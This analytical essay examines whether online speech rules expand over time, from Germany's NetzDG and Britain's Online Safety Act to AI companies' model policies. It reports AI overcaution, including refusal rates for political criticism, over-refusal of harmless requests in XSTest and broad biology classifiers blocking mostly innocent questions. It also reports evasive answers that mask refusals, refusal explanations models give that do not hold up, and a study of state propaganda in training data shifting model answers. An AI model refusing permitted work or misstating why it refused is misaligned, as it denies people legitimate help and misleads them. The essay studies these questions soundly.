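Parliament extended the law in 2020 and 2021. Networks had to report to the federal police any posts that suggested a serious crime, along with data identifying the user, and set up an appeals system. The regulator decided that messaging apps with large groups counted as social networks and opened proceedings against Telegram. Parliament also broadened several crimes in the Criminal Code. It became an offence, for instance, to approve of certain serious crimes that nobody had yet committed, such as by saying it would be good if someone executed a particular politician. Because NetzDG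 relied on the Criminal Code, changes like this one expanded what networks had to remove without an amendment to NetzDG.

Prosecutors soon used one of the new crimes to investigate people its sponsors hadn't had in mind. Parliament had outlawed "enemy lists", which neo-Nazis used to threaten journalists and others by publishing their addresses. In 2023 prosecutors investigated journalists working for Turkish media under the new section because they had shown a Turkish opposition figure's house in a report. The section exempts reporting on current events, and Holznagel knew of no verdict under it when he wrote.

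NetzDG widened within four years, but much of that didn't last. Google, Meta, TikTok and Twitter sued over the duty to report users to the police and largely won, because EU law mostly leaves the regulation of an online company to the member state where it is based. In February 2024 the EU's Digital Services Act took over. Its drafters borrowed the reporting duty and the appeals system from NetzDG, and it covers platforms of every size and every kind of illegal content across the EU, but its demands are weaker. In *Kampf gegen Hass und Hetze* (2024), the Bavarian government complained that the EU law contains no direct duty to delete and requires police reports only for crimes that threaten someone's life or safety, which leaves out most incitement to hatred. Bavaria also wanted criminal penalties for some breaches, but the EU did not adopt them. *Mixed feelings* (2024), a statement by HateAid,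 a German group that supports victims of online abuse, also calls the change a setback for German users.

A vaguer part of the Digital Services Act could reach lawful speech. It requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including harm to civic discourse. In *Regulating platform risk and design*, Keller, a Stanford lawyer who had long defended the act as a law about systems, describes asking a customised version of ChatGPT what this requires. Its answer included acting against "harmful" as well as illegal content, although the European Commission had said when it proposed the law that platforms should have no duty to remove lawful but harmful content. Keller thinks human compliance staff could easily reach the same answer. Her confidence in the act weakened in 2024, when the commissioner Thierry Breton told X to reduce risks arising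 from its interview with Donald Trump. Others in the Commission publicly rebuked him. The Commission's first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not anyone's opinions.

### Did other countries need the German example?

In *The Digital Berlin Wall*, Mchangama and Fiss (2019) counted 13 countries, plus the EU, that had adopted or proposed laws broadly like Germany's NetzDG. Nine of the 13 cited it. A second report in 2020 added Egypt and 11 others, for a total of 25. Of those 11, four cited NetzDG, two had an indirect link to it and five were linked to it only by the subject and content of their laws. Most of the 25 were flawed democracies or authoritarian states. Justitia, the Danish think tank that published both reports, campaigns for free speech.

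Russia's bill copied NetzDG most closely. Members of Vladimir Putin's party submitted it less than two weeks after Germany adopted NetzDG, with the same 24-hour deadline and two-million-user threshold. Other governments cited the German law but seemed not to know what was in it. Malaysia's communications minister defended a 2018 law against fake news by saying that Germany had its own "anti-fake news law", but NetzDG didn't specifically cover false news. A Venezuelan official said it made platforms delete whatever users reported as offensive. Venezuela's version gave networks six hours to remove content and threatened people who promoted hatred with 10 to 20 years in prison. These politicians were probably looking for a respectable precedent and could easily have found another.

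Mchangama and Fiss concede that several of the countries already had draconian controls and could have tightened them without Germany's NetzDG law. Russia, for example, had been adding political sites to its blocklist since 2014. EFF (2020) makes the same point about Turkey, Venezuela, Singapore and the Philippines, but adds that the law gave them legitimacy.

Turkey is the hardest case to interpret. In July 2020 its parliament passed a law that let courts cut a platform's bandwidth by up to 90 per cent, and the law's sponsors praised NetzDG. But the bill followed tweets that allegedly insulted President Erdoğan's daughter and son-in-law, and Turkey was already blocking several hundred thousand websites. The European Center for Populism Studies (2025) traces Turkey's digital controls to its own earlier practices, to China and Russia, and to technology supplied by Western companies. AidData's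 *Innovators and Emulators* also describes Turkey as learning from China and Russia.

Measuring NetzDG's influence would require a comparison with similar countries whose governments didn't know about the law, and there are none. Kenya issued a 24-hour rule for "undesirable" political content in June 2017, about six months before the German law took effect, without citing it. This is some evidence that governments were already moving in this direction. If NetzDG raised the chance of such a law by five percentage points in each of the 25 countries, it would account for about one extra law, not 25.

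Not all the copies of Germany's NetzDG survived. France's lower house passed a bill requiring platforms to remove certain content within 24 hours, and its preface cited NetzDG, but the country's Constitutional Council struck down the main provisions in 2020. Malaysia repealed its fake news law after a change of government. The German law probably gave other governments wording to copy, a way to move faster and an excuse, but it is much less likely to have made them want to censor.

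### Britain drops "legal but harmful"

Britain began with a broad plan and cut it back. The government's 2019 white paper proposed a "duty of care" for platforms that covered disinformation as well as terrorism and child abuse. A later bill would have required the largest platforms to assess lawful material that ministers considered harmful to adults, and to state in their terms of service how they would treat it. Keller describes some drafts as requiring platforms to remove speech that would be lawful offline. Conservative politicians and free-speech groups objected, and in November 2022 the government replaced these duties with tools for adults to filter out certain kinds of lawful content.

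The Online Safety Act became law in October 2023. Platforms have had to deal with illegal content since March 2025 and protect children from some lawful content, such as material encouraging eating disorders, since July 2025. Fines can reach £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

The act's list of "priority" offences, which platforms must take active steps to prevent, has since grown. Ministers can add an offence by regulation, which Parliament can reject but not amend. They have used this power to add the sharing of intimate images without consent, the sending of unwanted sexual images and the encouragement of serious self-harm. This is an example of cost-lowering, since each addition took far less effort than a new act would have. All the added conduct was already a crime, so the list does not yet cover lawful opinion.

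### Age checks spread

Rules requiring websites to check users' ages have grown faster than any other online speech rule. Louisiana began requiring pornography sites to check ages in January 2023, and about half of the American states followed. The Supreme Court upheld the Texas version in June 2025. Britain's checks began a month later and cover pornography and, on ordinary platforms, material about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. In the first weeks, X and Reddit put some posts about the wars in Gaza and Ukraine behind age checks. In December 2025 Australia went further and barred under-16s from having accounts on the main social media platforms. France, Denmark, Malaysia and others have since worked on similar limits, and Britain's government opened a consultation on one.

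These rules also burden adults, because a site can't find out who is a child without checking everyone. Adults who don't want to show their face or an identity document lose access to lawful material.

The histories of Britain and Australia count against the view that age checks for pornography led to those for social media. Britain passed an age-check law for pornography in 2017 and abandoned it in 2019 before it took effect, but broader checks came anyway. Australia declined in 2023 to require age checks for pornography and adopted its social media ban first. Its codes requiring checks on pornography sites took effect only in March 2026. Parents' alarm about phones and social media explains what both countries did better than any earlier rule does. A technical slope is still likely, because once companies have bought age-checking systems and users are used to them, a legislature can require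 them for another kind of content at little extra cost.

### China and the United States regulate answers

China has the broadest rules on AI output, and they were broad from the start. The draft measures for generative AI of April 2023 already contained the political prohibitions. The final version, which took effect that August, was milder in some respects. Regulators replaced a requirement that output be accurate with a duty to improve accuracy, and exempted systems that companies don't offer to the public. The measures remain the basis of Chinese AI regulation. Since September 2025 the government has also required labels on AI-generated content, and that December the internet regulator proposed limits on chatbots that imitate human companions, partly to protect minors and prevent emotional dependence. China therefore adopted political controls first and rules about users' welfare later,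 the reverse of the order that slippery-slope arguments warn of.

The United States is a clearer case of a government widening its own rule, and the rule came from opponents of AI guardrails. President Trump's July 2025 order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", applies to the language models that federal agencies buy. It bars the models' makers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgments into the answers, and it lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of such ideology. A buyer may choose what it buys, and the order says the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market.

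A year later the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, proposed a policy statement about the private market. According to Calvert (2026) in *Chilling Political Dissent*, the FTC fears that companies secretly train their models to produce "ideologically motivated distortions in a response to a factual question". Calvert, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, calls that premise speculative.

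The FTC's proposal extends the order's idea of ideological bias from the government's own purchases to chatbots in general. The purchasing rule may have made the idea familiar, but the same president wanted both policies. In December 2025 he had ordered the FTC to explain how the law on deception applies to AI models. The policy statement was still a proposal when the FTC asked for comments in July 2026, and such statements don't by themselves create new offences. This one could still make companies cautious about politically awkward answers, because the commission would decide which distortions were ideological.

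### Sexual deepfakes after the Grok scandal

In late December 2025 and January 2026, X users used the chatbot Grok to turn ordinary photographs of women, and some of children, into sexualised pictures. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, and the European Commission each opened an investigation into X.

Britain already had most of the law it needed. In 2015 Parliament made it a crime to share private sexual images in order to cause distress. The 2023 act removed the need to prove that motive for a basic offence and covered images that only appear to show someone. In 2025 Parliament also made it a crime to create such images. After the scandal, ministers brought that offence into force and proposed banning tools designed to make the images. These four steps took about ten years, and each built on the wording and experience of the last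 and probably made the next one easier. But all four concerned making or sharing intimate images without consent, and none brought the law closer to restricting political speech.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether real or AI-made. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This requirement is the part of the act most open to abuse, because platforms may delete lawful pictures or satire without checking carefully in order to meet the deadline, and the act has no specific penalty for false requests. Trump told Congress, apparently half in jest, that he would use the law too, because nobody got treated worse online. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to amend the AI Act to ban AI systems that make nonconsensual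 intimate images.

If rules on sexual deepfakes led to rules on political ones, we would expect the sexual deepfake rules to come first. But Texas outlawed certain election deepfakes in 2019 and sexual ones only in 2023, and California's governor signed laws on both in the same week of 2019. Legislators acted against whichever use of the new technology alarmed them at the time.

### Chatbots, minors and the "loophole" argument

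Laws on chatbots and minors are newer and less settled. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which act as friends or partners. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide, regularly remind minors that they are talking to a machine, and take reasonable measures to avoid giving them sexually explicit pictures. Governor Gavin Newsom signed this narrow bill in October 2025 and on the same day vetoed a broader one, which would have kept minors from companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. He said the broader bill might unintentionally amount to a complete ban. Its supporters can try again. In the US Senate, the bill that the RealClearWire critic objected to would ban AI companions for minors nationally.

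Britain and Canada have started from their online safety laws instead. Ofcom said in 2024 that the Online Safety Act already covered chatbots that let users share content with one another or that search the web. Chatbots that only talked to one person mostly fell outside it. In February 2026 the British government announced that it would close this "loophole" by amending a crime bill already before Parliament to apply the illegal-content duties to all chatbots. The Canadian government introduced the Safe Social Media Act in June 2026. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* tested four chatbots against seven harms that Canada's online safety law addresses, and about one in three attempts produced harmful content.

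Here an earlier restriction clearly helped bring about a later one. The British government reused the regulator, legal definitions and enforcement powers it already had, and argued that similar services should face similar rules. A legislature without an online safety act would have had to create all of this, as California partly did. The extension covers more services but doesn't add to the kinds of content that count as illegal. Its main risk to lawful speech is that chatbot companies will refuse to produce anything close to illegal. A social network can wait for a complaint before judging many of its users' posts, but a chatbot company has to decide what to allow each time its product writes an answer.

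### Safety laws that leave answers alone

Some AI safety laws hardly restrict content. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements but a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Neither law requires companies to make their models withhold particular opinions or facts.

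Two provisions of SB 53 affect speech. One forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, which restricts the company's statements, not the chatbot's. The other lets the state fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework. If a company voluntarily commits in its framework to having its model refuse certain biology questions, the state can enforce that promise until the company changes the framework.

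SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk limits how far the law can be widened. It requires a foreseeable chance of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident, and it excludes information already publicly available in a similar form. A political pamphlet can't meet that definition, so using SB 53 against dissent would require replacing the law's central definition, a much bigger step than adding an offence to Britain's list.

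### Do foreign speech laws reach chatbots elsewhere?

A government may also influence an AI model without passing any law about AI. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested this possibility with ten models from six companies. In March 2026 the researchers sent each model seven kinds of request about leaders and institutions in ten places, from an internet address in Australia. Five of the places actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). Two kinds of request were for political criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). Three were for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether the leader had done a good job, and two were for material justifying or joking about violence. With repetitions, the team collected 13,524 answers.

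The models refused 34 per cent of the flyers and limericks about restrictive places and 14 per cent of those about permissive ones. The gap varied widely between models.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
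| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

There was no such gap in refusals of requests for opinions or violent material. For both groups of places, models declined 41 per cent of opinion requests and more than 90 per cent of violent ones. When they gave an opinion, they were more likely to say that people should support the permissive governments, but also more likely to say that there was no good reason to protest against the restrictive ones. The model's reasoning mentioned "risk" in 57 per cent of those answers about restrictive places, compared with 12 per cent for permissive places.

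That last result suggests an innocent explanation for part of the gap. The flyer prompt mentioned a protest in the country concerned, and a protester in Thailand can go to prison for a flyer against the king. A model trained to avoid endangering people might refuse for that reason, which would also explain why models tended to refuse flyers more often than limericks. However, the user in the test was in Australia, where the flyer is legal.

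Speech laws alone don't explain how often Claude Sonnet 4 refused critical requests about Taiwan. Taiwan has robust protection for speech, yet the model refused 47.5 per cent of these requests, against 7.5 per cent for the other permissive places. China's claim to Taiwan may have made the subject look sensitive in the training text or to the people who designed the safety training. The Oversight Board's data aren't enough to separate these two explanations.

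The estimated effect is also very uncertain because the sample covers only ten places. After adjusting for the model, place and target, the researchers put the odds of a refusal at 8.6 times higher for restrictive places, with a plausible range from 2.8 to 27. They used the models directly, with the cloud providers' extra filters switched off, so users of the ordinary apps may get different results. The report is also inconsistent about Gemini 3 Flash. According to the text, the model refused none of the flyers or limericks, but the breakdown for Taiwan lists a 25 per cent refusal rate.

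The study's main limitation for slippery-slope arguments is that it took place at one time. It shows that models treated similar requests differently, but not whether refusals had increased or whether any safety rule had caused them. The models' own explanations for refusing are unreliable. Some models cited a general policy against criticising world leaders and then wrote a flyer against Trump. Suzor, who led the project for the board, says in *An Export We Don't Want* that the "clear implication" is that the models somehow reflect the restrictions of repressive countries. But the report says that it can't determine the cause and lists training data, safety training and deliberate restrictions as possibilities. Researchers could narrow down the cause by putting the same requests to one open-weight model before and after its safety training.

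### State media in the training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) compared a large public training dataset of Chinese web text with articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 per cent of the dataset, shared long passages with these articles. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so most came through other websites. Commercial models could also complete distinctive phrases from state media, which suggests that their developers had trained them on similar text.

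One of the six studies tested for a causal effect by further training three copies of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta with little Chinese in its original training, each on a different kind of Chinese text: news scripted by the government, state-controlled news on similar topics and dates that the government hadn't scripted, and ordinary web pages. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. The other texts moved its answers in the same direction but less strongly. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

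State propaganda can change a model's answers, at least in a fairly small model that researchers train this way. Propaganda's effect on commercial models is less certain, because outsiders don't know how companies mix and weight their training data. The researchers asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English. Human raters found GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to the Chinese government 75 per cent of the time. On subjects unrelated to China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time, as they would by chance. This is consistent with propaganda having influenced the model, but Chinese text that the state never influenced may also be friendlier to China. Across 37 countries whose main language is spoken mostly within their borders, models gave answers more favourable to the government in the local language where the press was less free. Waight and colleagues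 note that this is a correlation.

State propaganda can appear in American chatbots' answers without any government regulating the chatbots, so these findings are not examples of a safety rule expanding. According to AP, the researchers found no evidence that any government had intentionally tried to influence the answers. Some state influence on AI output would therefore exist even if companies and legislatures adopted no restrictions, and reducing it might require one. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a machine-learning specialist who worked on neither study, suggested to AP that developers avoid counting thousands of copies of one state narrative as thousands of independent voices. Developers could do this by filtering their training data, a technique that critics fear could be used for censorship.

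## Have AI companies' own restrictions grown since 2022?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, AI companies have tightened their limits on help with biology and hacking, and on what teenagers can see. But most have loosened their limits on political argument since early 2025. If narrow safety rules generally led to stricter political rules, the limits on political argument should have tightened too.

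### OpenAI's rules on politics and images

Since May 2024, OpenAI has published a Model Spec alongside its usage policies, describing how its models should behave. In February 2025, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced a revision built around "intellectual freedom". Under the revision, models should still refuse to give detailed bomb instructions, but they may discuss any subject as long as doing so causes no one serious harm.

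The blogger Mowshowitz describes the revision's three classes of content in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI prohibited only sexual content involving minors outright. It restricted dangerous information and private data, though a model could translate or summarise such material if the user supplied it. OpenAI classed erotica and gore as "sensitive", so a model could produce them in a suitable context, such as a medical one.

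OpenAI's October 2025 *Model Spec* also sorts rules by who can override them. Nobody can override a root-level rule, and only OpenAI can change a system-level one. Developers and users can switch off most of the rest. For example, a root-level rule forbids models from demeaning people for their religion or race, but a model should comply when a short, balding professor asks for insults about his height and hair.

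The root-level rule closest to political opinion forbids persuasion aimed at particular people or groups. A model may write a speech for a candidate, but it may not write a letter aimed at 32-year-old Black men about abortion, whichever side the letter takes. In Sunstein's terms, the rule is content-based but viewpoint-neutral. It also covers people who ask to be persuaded. In one of OpenAI's examples, a 41-year-old father wants the model to change his mind about a candidate, and the model should give him general arguments without tailoring them to him. OpenAI explains that otherwise anyone could get round the rule by pretending to be the person they wanted to manipulate. Preventing evasion makes the rule broader than its purpose requires, as in Volokh's red-light camera example, but the added breadth doesn't favour either side.

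In 2025 OpenAI loosened its rules on images of public figures but set stricter ones for video, perhaps because video is more convincing than a still picture. In March it began to let ChatGPT make images of public figures, which it had refused until then, and let people opt out of appearing in them. When it released its video app, Sora, that September, it blocked videos of living public figures who hadn't consented. In October it stopped users from making videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his estate complained.

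OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the latest revision on 29 October 2026. The revision reorganises the document around five values, including harm minimisation and human agency. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most rules are still defaults that users and developers can change, and that a model may take a side when asked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the "red lines", such as the ban on helping to make weapons of mass destruction, unchanged.

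According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI now puts less stress on physical harm when it explains the purpose of its root-level rules, and more on private information and breaches of the law. The 2025 version of the Model Spec already mentioned breaking laws. The shift in emphasis could still matter later, because the more closely OpenAI ties its firmest rules to the law, the more a new speech law could widen refusals without anyone amending the Model Spec, much as changes to Germany's Criminal Code widened what NetzDG covered.

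### The adult mode that never arrived

OpenAI said in its October 2025 Model Spec that many users and developers wanted a "grown-up mode", and that it was exploring how to allow erotica and gore in age-appropriate settings. Earlier that month, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that verified adults would be able to generate erotica from December. He did so while OpenAI was under scrutiny over ChatGPT's effects on its users, as Nolan (2025) notes in *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*. According to 404 Media's *ChatGPT's Hail Mary*, Altman said the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of caution about mental health, and that this had made it less useful to many people without such problems.

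OpenAI postponed the launch of adult content in ChatGPT to early 2026, then shelved it indefinitely in March. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), advisers warned that users might form unhealthy attachments to the chatbot. Investors saw little money in it and a large risk to the company's reputation, at a time when OpenAI faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths. OpenAI said it was refocusing on other products, TechSpot reported. In September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), there was no launch date and ChatGPT still limited erotica.

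Engineers also found it harder than expected to make the models produce sexual content reliably after training them to avoid it. When they added sexual material to the training data, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were difficult to filter out. The original restriction had therefore made it harder to go back. Volokh's cost-lowering mechanism describes how a first step, A, makes a later step, B, easier, but an A that makes it harder to return to the starting point, 0, also helps to keep a restriction in place. This difficulty probably wasn't decisive here, since the lawsuits and the investors' doubts would have remained even if the training had gone smoothly.

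### Guessing who is a teenager

The adult mode depended on keeping children out. OpenAI planned to do this with software that predicts a user's age from behaviour and account details. According to The Next Web, the software's error rate in internal tests was about 10 per cent. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18 and the software is wrong about one user in ten in each group. It would let 10 teenagers into the adult mode and apply the teenage rules to 90 teenagers and 90 adults, so half of the people under those rules would be adults.

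OpenAI dropped the adult mode but kept the age prediction, which it began rolling out in January 2026. An adult mistaken for a teenager can get the teenage rules lifted by sending a selfie to Persona, an outside verification company. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company has since August automatically placed anyone it believes to be under 18 in a separate version with stricter rules on self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and sexual or graphic content. OpenAI had already blocked romantic role-play for these users. Now the chatbot should also avoid romantic language, not encourage emotional dependence, and never imply that it has feelings or consciousness. Machine consciousness is a disputed idea, but the last rule limits only what the chatbot implies about itself, so a teenager can presumably still ask about theories of it.

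In under a year, OpenAI went from parental controls to age prediction to a separate product, and each step relied on the one before. Instagram's limits for teenagers grew in much the same way, and the same alternative explanation applies, since OpenAI was facing lawsuits over young users. More restrictions may follow if the current ones fail. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, found that the protections weren't working as OpenAI had promised.

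OpenAI has also changed how ChatGPT responds to adults in distress. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes an update, developed with more than 170 mental health experts, that cut unwanted responses by 65 to 80 per cent. The model now tries to recognise distress and point people towards help. A user who wanted to talk through dark thoughts without advice might experience this as a restriction, but the update doesn't remove any opinion or fact from ChatGPT's answers.

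### Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI

In August 2025, Anthropic loosened some of its rules and tightened others in a single revision. It replaced a ban on customers using Claude for any lobbying or campaign material with a narrower ban on deception, disruption of democratic processes and the targeting of voters. It also described its prohibitions on biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons in more detail and added rules against malicious hacking. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that restrictions on weapons content lead to restrictions on political content.

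Google first limited election questions as a temporary precaution, saying in December 2023 that its chatbot would answer fewer of them before the 2024 American election. It soon applied the limit in other countries that were holding elections. In March 2025, four months after Americans had voted, journalists found that Gemini still sometimes declined to name the sitting president. Google had apparently found it easier to leave the block in place than to decide which questions were safe. This rule about political information had expanded in both duration and subject, and it did not grow out of a rule about weapons. By March 2026 it had eased for at least some users. Gemini 3 Pro refused hardly any of the Oversight Board's requests for political criticism in free countries, though the ordinary app may be stricter.

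Meta reported in April 2025 that its Llama 4 models declined fewer than 2 per cent of requests on debated political and social topics, down from 7 per cent for Llama 3.3. But its rules for teenagers became stricter. Reuters revealed in August 2025 that internal guidelines had let Meta's chatbots hold "sensual" conversations with children. Meta deleted the passage, trained the chatbots to avoid romantic conversations and discussion of self-harm with teenagers, and in January 2026 suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters.

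xAI has mostly tightened after scandals. In July 2025 it told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and removed the instruction after Grok praised Hitler. In January 2026, under investigation over sexualised pictures, it stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Grok has nevertheless remained one of the chatbots most willing to write political argument.

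### Counting refusals

Written rules are a poor guide to what models do. OpenAI admits in both its 2025 and 2026 documents that its models do not fully follow the Model Spec. The alternative is to send models the same requests and count how many they answer.

The Future of Free Speech tested six chatbots with 140 prompts early in 2024, and the chatbots refused 40 per cent of them, as the journalist Tim Keary reported for Techopedia. Its next report (The Future of Free Speech, 2025) examined the usage policies and models of eight developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek from China. The tests used more than 500 prompts that asked for arguments and social media posts from particular viewpoints. The report found that refusals had declined since 2024 but remained inconsistent, and that the two Chinese companies' models were the most restrictive. Because the prompts and the companies both changed,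 the two reports are better evidence of the direction of the change than of its size.

SpeechMap, an open research project by a developer known as xlr8harder, has tested far more models. It asks each to write contentious speech on nearly 500 themes, which AIM Research's *Grok Snaps ChatGPT Hides and One Hacker Logged It All* describes as ranging from satire and protest to criticism of religion. Some requests are extreme. When asked to argue for outlawing Judaism, 10.5 per cent of models complied, and 16.1 per cent did so for Hinduism.

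In April 2025 the project's results showed that OpenAI's models had become less permissive over time, particularly on politics. The new GPT-4.1 series had regained some of that permissiveness but not all of it, according to All Global News' *AI Chatbot Controversy Test*. OpenAI had promised intellectual freedom two months earlier, so its policy changed before its models did. Grok 3 was more permissive, complying with 96.2 per cent of requests against an average of 71.3 per cent.

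Two later episodes with Grok show how easily these figures change, and why a rise in refusals is not by itself evidence that anyone chose to restrict more. When SpeechMap found that Grok 4 Fast was refusing more than earlier versions, xAI rewrote the model's system prompt. Without any retraining, the share of requests it completed rose from about 78 per cent to between 94 and 98 per cent, depending on the mode. Then in 2026 SpeechMap tested Grok 4.20 and found that it completed 98.2 per cent of requests when it reasoned before answering and 62.6 per cent when it didn't. SpeechMap's explanation is that training a model to reason can shift its other behaviour if developers don't monitor for it. If so, the 36-point gap arose by accident, within one model and under one company's policy.

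After that result, the average for Mistral, a French company, passed xAI's. Anthropic came 20th among the developers, with 39.3 per cent. In 2025, however, The Future of Free Speech ranked a Claude model third for openness and a Mistral model sixth. That ranking must depend on more than willingness to write, because the same report lists Mistral among the companies most willing to produce controversial content. Results also depend on the prompts. In November 2025 Anthropic published its own test with 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for the same thing from opposite political sides, and reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about 3 per cent. Claude seems to help with ordinary political argument and to decline much of the harsher material that SpeechMap asks for.

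Over-refusal tests instead measure how often a model declines plainly harmless requests. One of the first, XSTest, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, contains 250 safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" a computer process. Llama 2, Meta's model at the time, fully refused 38 per cent of them and partly refused another 22 per cent, while GPT-4 fully refused about 6 per cent. Those refusals came from crude pattern-matching on words like "kill", and developers have since reduced them a good deal. A model can do well on such a test and still decline to write political satire, which these tests aren't designed to measure.

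### Answers that neither refuse nor help

A refusal rate can also fall because a model gives vague replies instead of refusing. For example, a model might fully answer 60 out of 100 requests, refuse 35 and reply vaguely to 5, while its successor fully answers 60, refuses 15 and replies vaguely to 25. Refusals have fallen by more than half, but users get no more full answers than before.

For certain requests, OpenAI trains its models to give this middle kind of reply, which it calls a "safe completion". It offers some help but leaves out the harmful part. If a user asks for reasons to put Christians in camps, the model should decline and offer to discuss concerns about religion's role in public life. Most people would probably prefer that to a flat refusal, but someone who records only whether the model refused could easily count it as a success. The longitudinal study of OpenAI's models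 described earlier found the same shift from refusals towards neutral summaries.

SpeechMap therefore sorts answers into complete, evasive and denied. Of its 569,000 answers from 269 models, about 64 per cent are complete, 28 per cent are denied and 7 per cent are evasive. Those totals combine old and new models, so they don't show that compliance has dropped since April 2025, when the average was 71 per cent.

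A language model sorts the answers into categories, and in 2026 the project replaced GPT-4o with the cheaper Grok 4.1 Fast as the judge. The overall totals barely changed, but about 31,000 individual judgments did, and 97 per cent of those changes were into or out of the evasive category. More than a third of the answers that Grok labels evasive had a different label under GPT-4o. Judges agree least about evasion, which is where one would expect a company to hide a political restriction.

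For most models, the share of complete answers shifted by only about one percentage point. The table shows some of the models with the largest shifts.

| Model | Complete answers, old judge | Complete answers, new judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 82.5% | 74.6% |
| Phi-3 Mini (Microsoft) | 53.7% | 64.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.5% | 50.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.9% | 29.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.1% | 20.8% |

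Anthropic's average fell by 3.6 points although none of its models had changed. A newspaper comparing this year's score with last year's could report a tightening that never happened. The new judge also comes from a company on the leaderboard, but the project tested several possible judges on 400 answers and found that they mostly agreed on overall scores.

The written rules and the counts both suggest that most American companies' models will now write more political argument than they would in 2024, but none of these tests shows that political restrictions have disappeared. As Suzor points out, models in the Oversight Board's study were still more than twice as likely to refuse requests to criticize repressive governments as requests to criticize free ones.

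### Biology and hacking

Restrictions on help with dangerous tasks have grown with the models' abilities. Anthropic switched on classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. That September it said it had cut false positives (harmless requests flagged by mistake) to a tenth of their level when it first described the system.

Anthropic then greatly widened the block, launching Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier flags a request, the system sends it to a weaker model, at first Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Other classifiers did the same for hacking, and on average the rerouting affected fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company says that the model could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon,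 and that building a precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

Harmful and harmless requests are hard to tell apart in biology. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen, and scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from toxic parts of snake venom. Anthropic deals with this by adding a "safety margin", a band of requests its classifier blocks even though they are very probably harmless. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

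In August Anthropic loosened its biology restrictions on Fable 5. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should catch, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples produced from the rules. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related rerouting to a weaker model fell by about 85 per cent. Fable 5 now answers most questions about lab results or symptoms itself. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, so Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

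This episode fits Volokh's mechanism of lines that take too much work to draw. The company blocked nearly everything because sorting the questions took a lot of work, and it blocked less once it had done that work. However, the 85 per cent fall is in all rerouted requests, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of those were harmless. Even a very accurate classifier would mostly stop innocent people. If 20 out of a million biology questions came from someone dangerous, a classifier that caught all 20 but also flagged 1 per cent of the rest would block about 10,000 harmless questions.

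Anthropic tightened its hacking rules again after the launch. When it redeployed Fable 5 with a new hacking classifier, it acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic has also extended the rerouting of requests from its most capable public model to Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

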